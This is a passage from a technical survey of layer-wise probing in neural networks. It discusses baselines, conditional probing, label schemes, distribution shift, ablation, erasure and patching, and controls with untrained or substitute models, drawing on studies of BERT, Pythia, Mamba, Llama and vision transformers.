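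Braun rebuilt the baseline with eight random seeds and found that its contribution to T had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution (the distribution of T when the labels are shuffled). The original test had treated the baseline as exact. If the two sources of noise are independent, their combined standard deviation is between √(1 + 1.30²) = 1.64 and √(1 + 1.56²) = 1.85 times the original one. Including the baseline's noise raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, so Braun reports no detection.

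This problem did not appear in the simulations because the surface feature used to divide the texts was closely related to what made them differ. In real text, any one feature is only a rough proxy for what makes texts differ, so the division is almost arbitrary. Averaging the baseline over many divisions would probably reduce the noise but not remove it, because every division reuses the same reference texts.

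Fixing the examples seems better than correcting the curve afterwards. In the Pile audits, where the sets were well matched from the start, the baseline varied by only 3 or 4 points across the layers. Researchers who write their own examples can go further and change only the words that carry the property being probed, as with "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", although even these pairs differ in vocabulary.

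### Subtracting what the embeddings already contain

Datasets also differ in how many of their labels can be predicted from the word alone. Correcting for this by subtracting the layer-0 score from the score at every other layer lowers the curve but doesn't change its shape or the layer where it peaks.

Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing, which can change the shape. The probe reads the embedding x₀ and the vector xₖ side by side, and its score is compared with that of a probe that has zeros in place of xₖ:

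conditional score = score of [x₀, xₖ] − score of [x₀, 0]

Suppose that in a sample of 100 words, the word itself determines the part of speech for 90 and context determines it for the other 10. A probe on the embeddings gets the first 90 right. A probe on a late layer gets all 10 context-dependent words right but only 60 of the other 90, because the layer has lost some information about word identity. Subtracting the embedding probe's score of 90 from the late-layer probe's score of 70 gives −20 points, as if the layer had contributed nothing. A probe that reads both the embedding and the late-layer vector could get all 100 right, which gives a conditional score of +10.

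In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the ordinary curve for parts of speech declined in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that part-of-speech information missing from the embeddings remained available in much deeper layers, and that most of the decline came from losing information the embeddings already contained. Conditioning reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but did not change the results for named entities or sentiment. A late decline therefore has different causes for different properties, even in one model.

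Conditional probing can also test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that ELMo's first recurrent layer beats the second on parts of speech partly because it makes words easier to identify. Subtracting the embedding score leaves 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. Word identity therefore seems to explain about half of the first layer's lead.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, used the previous layer as the baseline instead:

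gain at layer k = score of [xₖ₋₁, xₖ] − score of xₖ₋₁

This measures how much a layer adds, while ordinary accuracy measures how much is available there. The two can peak at layers that are far apart. In the invented noun-number example, the probe at the full stop was most accurate at layer 8, but its accuracy rose most between layers 2 and 4.

Kunz and Kuhlmann trained small neural network probes on seven BERT models, each for a different language. Two tasks were about parts of speech, one for words that had their most common tag and one for words that had a less common tag. The other two were to find a word's parent (the word it depends on) and its grandparent (the word the parent depends on). The table gives the average layer at which each measure was highest.

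| Task | Accuracy | Conditional score over embeddings | Gain over previous layer | Share of gains from layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tag | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Less common tag | 6.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy and the conditional score over the embeddings mostly peak in the middle of the network, while the largest gains over the previous layer come near the start. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that these layer-to-layer gains are closer to what people mean by a pipeline. In a hand-built pipeline, the part-of-speech tagger is the stage that adds the tags, even if later stages keep them. They also conclude that the features that help most are surprisingly shallow.

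This measure is useful, but large gains in the early layers do not show that those layers resolve most of the difficult cases. The first layer is the first that can use context, so it can resolve every case that needs only a neighbouring word. The measure also ignores losses, so if information disappears at one layer and returns at a later one, its return counts as a new gain.

Kunz and Kuhlmann predicted that less common tags would emerge later than common ones because they depend more on context. Accuracy did peak later for less common tags, but the largest gain came earlier. In five of the seven models, conditional scores also fell more steeply in later layers for less common tags than for common ones. This makes it less likely that less common tags are the reason part-of-speech information remains available in later layers, as the work of Hewitt and colleagues had suggested they were.

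The results also differed between models. For common tags, the first three layers provided 47% of the gains in the German model and 97% in the Hebrew one. The models had different training data and the probes used different sentences, so it is impossible to tell how much of this difference comes from the models. Generalising from a profile of English BERT requires at least some caution.

### Label schemes

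Researchers who use the same sentences still have to choose the labels. Linguists have several schemes for semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In "Maria bought a car", Maria is Arg0 in PropBank, which numbers its main roles. She is an Agent in VerbNet, which has about 30 general roles, and a Buyer in FrameNet, whose roles are specific to a type of situation.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, applied all three schemes to the same sentences and probed multilingual BERT. Their linear probes combined all the layers using learned weights, one set for the verb and another for the participant.

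For the participant ("Maria"), the probes relied on much the same layers under every scheme, and probes for grammatical dependencies used these layers too. For the verb ("bought"), the probes again relied on layers similar to those for dependencies when the labels came from English PropBank, but with VerbNet and FrameNet labels they relied more on the lower layers that were useful for identifying words. Kuznetsov and Gurevych's explanation is that VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to groups of related verbs, so information about which verb is present helps predict the label.

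The German data support this explanation. German PropBank uses the same numbered labels as English PropBank, but the probes' weights for verbs looked like those for VerbNet and FrameNet. Other researchers had created the German labels by converting a FrameNet corpus to PropBank style, and the numbering stayed consistent within each type of situation. The German labels therefore depended on the verb's group in a way the English ones did not.

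The schemes also differ in how many labels the probes had to choose from. In English, PropBank had 5, VerbNet 23 and FrameNet 189, and this difference alone might change the mixing weights. But German PropBank, with only 10 labels, still produced weights similar to those for German FrameNet, which had 300. This suggests that what the labels depend on matters more than how many there are. Only the general pattern deserves much confidence, because the German dataset was small, with 5,500 role examples, and mixing weights are an unreliable guide to exact layers.

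This matters for the pipeline claim that semantic roles come after dependencies, because Tenney and colleagues took their semantic roles from PropBank, the scheme most closely tied to syntax. With FrameNet labels, their probes might have relied more on lower layers for the verb, so the claim depends partly on the choice of PropBank.

### Distribution shift

A model's late layers may do badly on a dataset because the dataset differs from the model's training data. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) call this distribution shift the primary cause of late-layer decline in vision transformers, which process image patches much as language models process tokens.

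They were responding to the claim by Skean and colleagues that autoregressive training causes the mid-depth hump. The four vision models that showed no hump in that study had been trained on ImageNet, the test dataset, so the test could not show whether a hump would appear with unfamiliar images.

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on 11 image datasets. Probes on the late layers did well on photographs of flowers, but on images with added noise, accuracy peaked at an earlier layer and then declined. After they fine-tuned the model on each dataset, probe accuracy was highest at the end of the network.

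This is good evidence that a late decline depends on the combination of model and data, but "primary cause" is too strong. They inferred distribution shift from the accuracy of the fine-tuned model, which also depends on how hard the images are to classify. Besides making the images familiar, fine-tuning also trains the last layers to produce the same labels that the probe is trained to predict, so the late decline would probably disappear even if unfamiliar images had not caused it.

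Odonnat and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger study of 15 vision models and 18 datasets. The harder a dataset was for probes on the last layer, the more the probes gained by moving to the best layer and reading point (a rank correlation of 0.87). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a dataset on which the last layer already scores 99.6% has almost no room for improvement. Their test with corrupted photographs is more convincing, because the categories stayed the same while the images became less familiar. They describe the findings as observational, because the models differ in architecture, training objective and data.

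The evidence from language models is much more limited. The same study included nine of them but did not test whether the advantage of earlier layers grew with distribution shift. The residual stream at 60% of depth gave better text classification than the last layer in eight of the nine models, but by at most 1.3 percentage points.

For language models, the training objective is a well-supported alternative explanation. Distribution shift can't explain the differences Voita and colleagues found between their models' late layers, because the models were trained on the same data. Both causes could still operate together, with the objective determining what the late layers specialise in and that specialisation reducing probe accuracy more on unfamiliar text.

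One could test this by probing a Pythia model for the same property in several kinds of text, from held-out Pile documents to dialects or formats that are rare in the Pile, with matched labels and context lengths. If distribution shift matters, the late decline should be steeper for the less familiar text. The answer would help developers of activation monitors, who often train them on synthetic conversations and then run them on real ones, where a different layer may work best.

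## Whether the model uses a property where a probe reads it best

After a model processes "The keys in the drawer are old.", a probe on the final full stop may detect that the subject is plural. That information helps the model predict "are" instead of "is" earlier in the sentence, but it is of little use at the full stop. A good probe score therefore doesn't show that the model uses the property at that point. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether its output gets worse.

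### Readable, needed and computed

A property is readable at a layer if a probe can recover it there. The model needs the property at that layer if removing it there makes the model worse at its task. A block computes the property if it derives it instead of passing on what earlier blocks wrote.

A model may compute a property at one depth and use it at another, and a probe may read it best at a third. Suppose block 3 computes a noun's number, block 9 uses it, and no block deletes it. A probe can then read the number from layer 3 to the last layer, and its accuracy could peak anywhere in that range. But removing the number would cause errors only between blocks 3 and 9.

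### Ablation, erasure and patching

The simplest intervention ablates the probe's own direction. The researcher scales the probe's weight vector to length 1, which gives ŵ, and subtracts the part of each activation h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

The remaining blocks then run on h′. Removing any direction might do some damage, so the researcher also removes random directions for comparison.

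Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a linear probe, removes the probe's direction from all the activations, and fits a new probe to what is left, repeating until a new probe does no better than guessing. The researcher then removes all the collected directions at once while the model runs. If the procedure finishes, no newly fitted linear probe can recover the property, so this counts as erasure. The right comparison is removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

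Activation patching puts information back instead of taking it away. The researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one that leads to a different answer. She then copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and lets the later blocks continue from there:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's score for the clean answer. A recovery of 1 means the copied activation was enough to restore that answer. Patching therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient, while erasure tests whether the model relies on the information it contains.

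### Early tests in BERT and GPT-J

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT-base needs to predict words. In the first experiment, they erased each property from the last layer, with the words visible in the input. Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
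|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could tell fairly well where phrases start, but erasing that information did the model no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that a model may not need a property at a layer where a probe can read it.

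They then erased properties from one layer at a time. When BERT had to predict masked words, erasing part of speech (12 classes) did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. When the words were visible, probes read part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but erasing it did the most damage at layer 11, where it lowered BERT's accuracy by 41 percentage points more than removing random directions did.

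The experiment supports the claim that later blocks need something the erasure removed. Elazar and colleagues go further and say that it reveals which layers are responsible for processing a property, but an earlier block may have computed what was removed. The damage also depends on how well later blocks can repair it. With the words visible, erasing part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered later probes' accuracy by 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for a higher layer. An early layer can therefore look unimportant because the model has many blocks left to rebuild the property.

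In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found a mismatch between two kinds of intervention. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J knew, such as the country Paris is in. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of patching. They added noise to the embeddings of "Paris", restored the clean activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Separately, they edited the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a false answer.

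The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. The edits worked almost perfectly at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. With other editing methods and goals, such as making the model forget the fact, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They conclude that tracing shows where the model carries a fact, not where best to change it. For the same reason, the layer where an intervention has the largest effect need not be where the model computes the property.

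### Removing one direction leaves the property readable

The most detailed comparison of probing and ablation curves is in *Refit the Probe*, which uses three tasks. In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at every position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, it tracks the order of three objects as they swap and rotate. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are open, from 0 to 10. The paper covers four-layer models trained from scratch, including Transformers, Mamba models and recurrent networks, and three larger pre-trained models that were fine-tuned.

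It reports damage as a share of the accuracy the model had above chance:

relative drop = (clean − ablated) / (clean − chance)

After ablating a probe's direction, the paper fitted a new probe to the ablated activations. If the ablation had removed the property, the new probe should have failed. In the four-layer models, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, ablation had reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third, so it had removed something important, but a new probe could still read the bracket depth.

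The paper explains this with an activation that stores a label y twice, h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads only the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it also uses the first copy, but doesn't change if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because the activation still contains y.

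The example depends on the probe giving one copy no weight. A ridge probe would give both the same weight, so ablating its direction would remove both. Real activations are rarely so symmetrical, and the refitted probes show that copies usually survive ablation. The check requires only one extra probe fit, so there is little reason to skip it.

### Where ablation does the most damage

The paper ablated the probe's direction at each layer in turn in the pre-trained models. These are the results for the bracket task, with standard deviations across four fine-tuning runs. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last is layer 11 in Pythia-160M and layer 23 in the other two models.

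| Model | Peak of probe accuracy | Relative drop at that layer | Peak of ablation damage | Relative drop at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Layer 11 | 18.6% ± 3.9 | Layer 7 | 30.2% ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | Layer 22 | 3.8% ± 4.5 | Layer 9 | 21.2% ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | Layer 23 | 0.7% ± 0.6 | Layer 19 | 46.3% ± 19.9 |

In all three models in the paper, ablation did the most damage at a lower layer than the one where the probe read the property best.

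The evidence for this is much stronger in Mamba-130M than in the Pythia models. With only four runs, the average drop at layer 7 of Pythia-160M has a standard error of about 9.5 points. The gap between 30.2% and 18.6% could easily be chance, especially as layer 7 has the highest of 12 noisy averages. The probe's peak in this model is also less meaningful because several layers are nearly tied. Depending on the run, probes first came within half a point of their best accuracy between layers 6 and 10, a range that includes layer 7.

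In Mamba-130M, the damage from ablation fell from 46.3% at layer 19 to 0.7% at layer 23, while probe accuracy rose to 99.0%. Noise can't explain a fall that large. The model must still carry bracket depth at layer 23, because bracket depth is the answer it has to give and only a normalisation step and the output layer remain. The output layer must therefore be reading it along other directions. This means the ablation curve measures how much the model depends on one particular direction, a dependence the paper calls fragility.

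The other tasks did not show peaks at different layers. In Pythia-160M, both peaks were at layer 11 for parity and for permutations. The largest drop for parity was 3.6%, with a standard deviation of 6.4. In Mamba-130M, the drop at every layer was less than three times the drop from a random direction.

### Erasing a larger subspace

Ablating one direction in the four-layer models lowered performance on parity and permutation tasks by at most 4.9%. Using INLP to erase up to 100 of the 128 dimensions lowered it by 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while erasing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by under 4%.

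The pre-trained models showed the same contrast on parity when up to 256 of 768 dimensions were removed. The relative drop was 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. The paper concludes that the models use the readable information and that the near-zero results came from the measurement method.

The second conclusion is the more valuable one. For parity and permutations, nearly all these tests were at or close to the last block, where the probe's label is also the model's answer. The output layer is almost a linear probe, so erasing everything a linear probe can read was bound to ruin the answer. Because the right result was known in advance, the experiment is a good test of method, and erasure produced that result but single-direction ablation did not. But the experiment is weak evidence about whether models need the properties that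 probes can read in middle layers.

In one run with a four-layer Mamba model, a new probe was only 51.4% accurate on parity after INLP removed 23 directions, but the model still solved the task. This should be almost impossible at the last block, so the new probe may have missed information that was still there.

The paper describes several limits. In the pre-trained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before INLP hit its limit of 256 directions, so most of these erasures were incomplete. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia-160M on parity. On the bracket task, removing random subspaces did so much damage (0.42 in Pythia-160M, compared with 0.92 for erasing the property) that the comparison is much less clear. The experiments did not erase the property at every layer, so the paper has no layer-by-layer curve of the model's reliance on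 the property to compare with the probing curve.

### One architecture, several profiles

The same paper found that the shape of the probing curve depends on the task. These are average probe scores for its four-layer models, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model and task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, parity | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
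| Transformer, brackets | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mamba, parity | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Mamba, brackets | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Bracket depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a probe can easily read it from any layer that keeps a running count. Parity needs more processing. The claim that "Transformers build up information gradually" would be true of only one of these tasks.

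A further experiment changed only what the models learned to predict. Some four-layer Transformers learned to predict the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, and others learned to predict the depth. At layer 2, probes for the bracket type were 96% accurate in the first group and 54% in the second, with chance at 50%. The probing procedure, inputs and positions were the same for both groups, so the difference must come from the models.

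This result may not extend to larger models. In Pythia and Mamba models with 1.4 billion parameters, an apparent difference of this kind disappeared in a comparison of models with similar task accuracy. The paper's predictions of which profile each of three new tasks would produce were also all wrong.

### A good probe can find a direction the model ignores

Ablation curves also depend on how researchers fit the probe. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared ridge probes, which penalize large weights, with linear probes that don't. The probes read a person's year of birth from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, at the last token of the person's name.

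To test a probe's direction, they took a prompt about someone born in, for example, the 1920s and replaced the activation's value along that direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction, its prediction should move towards the 1980s. They also trained a direction specifically so that these swaps would move the prediction as intended.

| Direction | Error of the readout | Error after the swap | Angle to the swap-trained direction |
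|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The probe without a penalty had the lowest readout error, but swapping along its direction had no effect. The error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap. The ridge probe's readout was less accurate, but its direction worked almost as well for swapping as the one trained for that purpose.

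The reason is how regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations,

weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose the model uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 1, while another direction barely varies, with variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction that barely varies. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

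Testing on held-out data doesn't always reveal the problem. It did in Llama-2-7B, where the probe without a penalty had a higher error than the ridge probe on held-out people. But in a small Transformer trained on artificial sequences, the probe without a penalty had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's held-out error, and interventions along its direction still had almost no effect.

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes interventions work best. Too strong a penalty also made the interventions worse, so increasing it doesn't always help. Their evidence covers only numerical labels and one large model, and they chose the best ridge probe using the same kind of swap they used to score it. This probably didn't inflate the result much, because they had only about a dozen penalties to choose from.

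Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) found a related problem with yes-or-no labels. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down probes for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. When they changed the penalty on a logistic probe, its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely between no penalty and the strongest one.

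They therefore used a different truth probe, with no penalty to choose, for their main tests. Removing its whole direction changed 18% of the model's answers. Removing the 16 features most aligned with it changed only 6%, while removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 12%. So the direction seems to combine information the model uses with information it mostly doesn't use. An ablation curve could dip at a layer simply because the probe there gave more weight to the second kind of information.

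### Finding where a property is computed

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, argue that the layer where a probe is most accurate may only retain information that earlier layers computed. They propose using the layer where the probe's score rises fastest instead, which they call the belief point. In Gemma-2-2B, the belief point was layer 14 for truthfulness, 15 for reasoning, 21 for sentiment and 22 for toxicity.

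Their argument against the accuracy peak is sound, but the alternative score also has problems. It is the length of the activation along the probe's direction, averaged over positive examples, so it tends to rise as activations grow with depth, even if the blocks add no information. This favours late belief points. Toxicity was readable from the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, so it is doubtful that the model first computes it at layer 22. In Llama-3.2-1B, the belief point for truthfulness was layer 1, where the probe was only 55.2% accurate.

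Palit and colleagues also intervened at the belief points. In Gemma-2-2B, removing features that contributed only to the toxicity probe lowered the probe's score from 103 to 41 without changing the predicted next token. This is some evidence that the prediction didn't depend on those features, though the method had already excluded features that it linked to the predicted token. The tests don't compare the belief point with other layers, so they don't show that the model computes toxicity there.

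Kunz and Kuhlmann measured each layer's gain over the previous layer. This is a better starting point because it uses accuracy and is less sensitive to activation length, but a gain may still come from reformatting information that was already there.

Patching can give a clearer answer when the computation is simple. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer Transformers to close brackets of several types in the right order, which requires finding the most recent unclosed bracket. Patching the closing position restored none of the model's accuracy before the second attention layer and all of it after. Blocking attention to the relevant bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random token. The model therefore retrieves the bracket in the second attention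 layer.

The models' activations also contained bracket depth, but ablating the directions that probes had found for it did little harm. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models don't need those directions. The models may still need depth, which could survive in other directions, as it did in *Refit the Probe*. Sharma and colleagues' own further tests suggest that the depth and distance directions help guide attention in the second layer.

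The location is unusually clear here because the model has one attention head per layer and the task depends on a single earlier token. In a larger model, several blocks may each contribute, so recovery would rise gradually.

### Interventions are instruments too

One could object that ablation curves are no more trustworthy than probing curves, since both depend on the researcher's choices. The experiments above support much of this objection. Ablation can fail to remove the property, later blocks can repair the damage, and removing many dimensions can break the model regardless of what those dimensions contain.

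Erasure can also remove more than the property it targets. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving the correct labels back to BERT and retraining its output layer. For part-of-speech tags with 12 classes, word prediction accuracy rose from 62% to 97%, so losing the labels could account for the damage. For grammatical dependencies, where INLP had removed 738 of 768 dimensions, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so much of the damage came from losing something other than the labels.

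Patching has its own artefacts. *Refit the Probe* cites a 2024 finding by Makelov and colleagues that changing activations within a subspace can produce the expected change in output by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Swapping in values from real inputs, as Emneby and colleagues did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Still, probes and interventions are more informative together, because they mostly fail for different reasons. An intervention can reveal that a probe succeeded by using information the model ignores, and a new probe fitted after an intervention can reveal that the property was not removed. The table gives the best-supported reading of each combination of results, assuming that a refitted probe fails after the erasure and that erasing a random subspace of the same size does little damage.

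| Probe score | Damage from erasure | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large | Later blocks need this information, or something closely tied to it, in linear form. An earlier block may have computed it. |
| High | Small | Later blocks don't need it in linear form at this layer. They may rebuild it, or the model may already have used it. |
| Above chance but low | Large | Later blocks probably build on a partial version of the property. |

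BERT's part-of-speech information at layer 3, with masked words, seems to fit the last row of the table. Agreement between probe score and damage means least at the final layer if the label is also the model's answer, because both are then almost guaranteed to be high. A difference between the two peak layers means little if the ranges of layers that score close to each peak overlap.

The amount of causal evidence needed depends on the purpose. A monitor can work with information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use, provided the information stays readable on the inputs the monitor will run on. Anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour at a layer, or to claim that the model relies on a property there, also needs evidence from an intervention.

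## Controls that separate the model's contribution from the probe's

A researcher can find out how much of a profile's shape comes from the model by changing only the model and keeping the examples, probe and score the same. Any difference between the two profiles then comes from that change. The simplest change is to replace the trained model with an untrained version of it.

### Untrained networks

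An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Probes trained on its activations usually still beat chance, as they did in Alain and Bengio's digit-classification network, because random weights pass on information about the input.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found this in LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) with an embedding layer and two recurrent layers. The probes, small neural networks with 1,000 hidden units, assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The trained network in the table is a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

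| Network | Labelled data for the probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | All | 90.6% | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Untrained | All | 90.2% | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Trained | 1% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Untrained | 1% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 68.7% |

With all the labelled data, the untrained network's profile was a hump, and its best layer was only about three points behind the trained network's. Training can't explain that hump, so it must come from the architecture, the probe and the data. A random recurrent layer mixes information about neighbouring words into each word's vector. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe then memorises which tags go with which combinations of words. As evidence, they found that probes identified neighbouring words better from untrained networks than from any trained one. With 1% of the data, the probe has too few combinations to memorise, and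 the untrained network's profile declines from the embedding layer onwards.

Subtracting the untrained curve from the trained one gives a better idea of what training contributed. With all the data, the differences at layers 0, 1 and 2 are 0.4, 3.0 and 6.4 points. The gap doubles between layers 1 and 2, even though the trained curve barely changes. It grows partly because the random second layer scrambles information that the trained one preserves, so the increase doesn't show that the trained second layer computed anything new.

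*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. (The title refers to a study in which standard methods appeared to find brain activity in a dead fish.) The test fits the same probe to B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

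Probes on every layer of BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews well above chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer of 100 randomly initialised BERTs. At the usual 5% threshold, this means at least five of the random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer. The probe's input was an average over tokens, which can reveal which words a review contains even when the embeddings are random. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained BERT beat the random networks.

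The paper also probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places, using their names. This time it randomised the blocks but kept the trained embeddings. R² was already about 0.45 at layer 0 and fell to about 0.38 after the last random block, as expected, since each random block adds material unrelated to geography to the residual stream. In the trained model R² rose slightly, and by the final layers it was about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. That number is so large mostly because the random networks' scores were very similar. The trained blocks added much less to R² than the embeddings did.

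Untrained networks can also score at chance. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied Transformers that start at one item and follow a chain of links to another. One, a looped Transformer, runs the same few blocks repeatedly. When this model was untrained, probes for the steps of the chain scored within 0.008 of chance at every layer. A probe can infer much of a film review's sentiment from its words, but it can't tell where a chain of four links ends from any single token. An untrained baseline is therefore most important for properties that a probe could guess from the words.

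### Random inputs and partly random weights

Randomising the input is a much weaker control. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect concepts such as ambition and envy in short texts. As a control, they trained the probes on activations from random tokens and tested them on the real texts. Accuracy fell to around 50% at every layer of all seven models. They concluded that the probes had not learned the concepts by themselves.

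That conclusion is too strong. Random tokens contain no information about the label, so any probe trained on them would score at chance, however much it normally contributes to the accuracy. In the same study, a probe on the average of Llama-3-8B's layer-0 embeddings detected ambition with 87% accuracy. That probe would also pass the control, even though no block had processed the embeddings. A control with random blocks would have been more informative, because it keeps the words and removes only what the blocks learned.

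A random network differs from a trained one in many ways at once, so the gap between them doesn't show which feature of the trained weights matters. Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct the input to each layer of an image network. To separate the effects of different features, they randomised one layer at a time but copied a single property from its trained version: the weight matrix's input and output directions (its singular vectors), how much it scales each direction (its singular values), how often each unit is active, or the settings of the layer's normalisation step.

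Copying the directions made the input easier to recover in 11 of 13 networks, while copying the strengths or the activity rates made it harder in all 13. In ResNet50 these effects nearly cancelled out. On average, R² was only 0.003 lower for the trained layers than for random ones, although copying the directions alone raised it by 0.035. Training may therefore have changed a network even if its curve is similar to a random network's.

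The random layers also explained why two profiles differed. In the last layer of VGG16, R² was 0.98 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 (10 image classes) and 0.75 for one trained on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Averaged over all layers, the difference was 0.124 with the trained weights and 0.123 with random weights in the probed layer, so it came almost entirely from each layer's inputs rather than its own weights. The same approach should work for a Transformer's weight matrices, though these experiments covered only image networks.

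### Substitute models

A probe that predicts what a model is about to do may be detecting the model's decision or just the kind of prompt that usually leads to it. One way to check is to give the same prompts to a different model and use its activations to predict the first model's behaviour.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests for mildly objectionable writing, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether it would ask one. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so chance is 0.5) was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

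The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on Llama-3.2-1B, which had not produced any of the responses. The small model's margin over chance was about 60% of the large model's. Jalal-Kamali attributes this to some prompts being more ambiguous than others, a difference that any competent model represents.

The remaining 14 points could reflect the large model's decision, but Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that the larger model may also represent the prompts in more detail. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because with 100 prompts the score of 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.05. A better substitute would be a model of similar size that rarely asks clarifying questions. If that model's activations predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama's own do, we would have little reason to think the probe detects a decision specific to Llama.

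Interventions gave stronger evidence that the large model uses this information. At layer 40, adding a direction associated with clarifying questions raised their share from 40% to 86% on test prompts. Removing the direction from all 80 layers lowered it from 42% to 18% on one half of the prompts and from 46% to 10% on the other, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Because the removal covered every layer, it doesn't show where on the plateau the information matters. The paper gives only one score for the small model, at its deepest probed layer, so we can't tell whether its profile has a similar shape.

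### Models whose algorithm is known

The most direct test of a profile would use a model in which we already know what each layer does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) can build such a model by compiling a short program into the weights of a working Transformer. One example program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The compiled model has two blocks. The first block's MLP marks each token as "x" or not, and the second block's attention layer averages those marks. The other attention layer and MLP do nothing.

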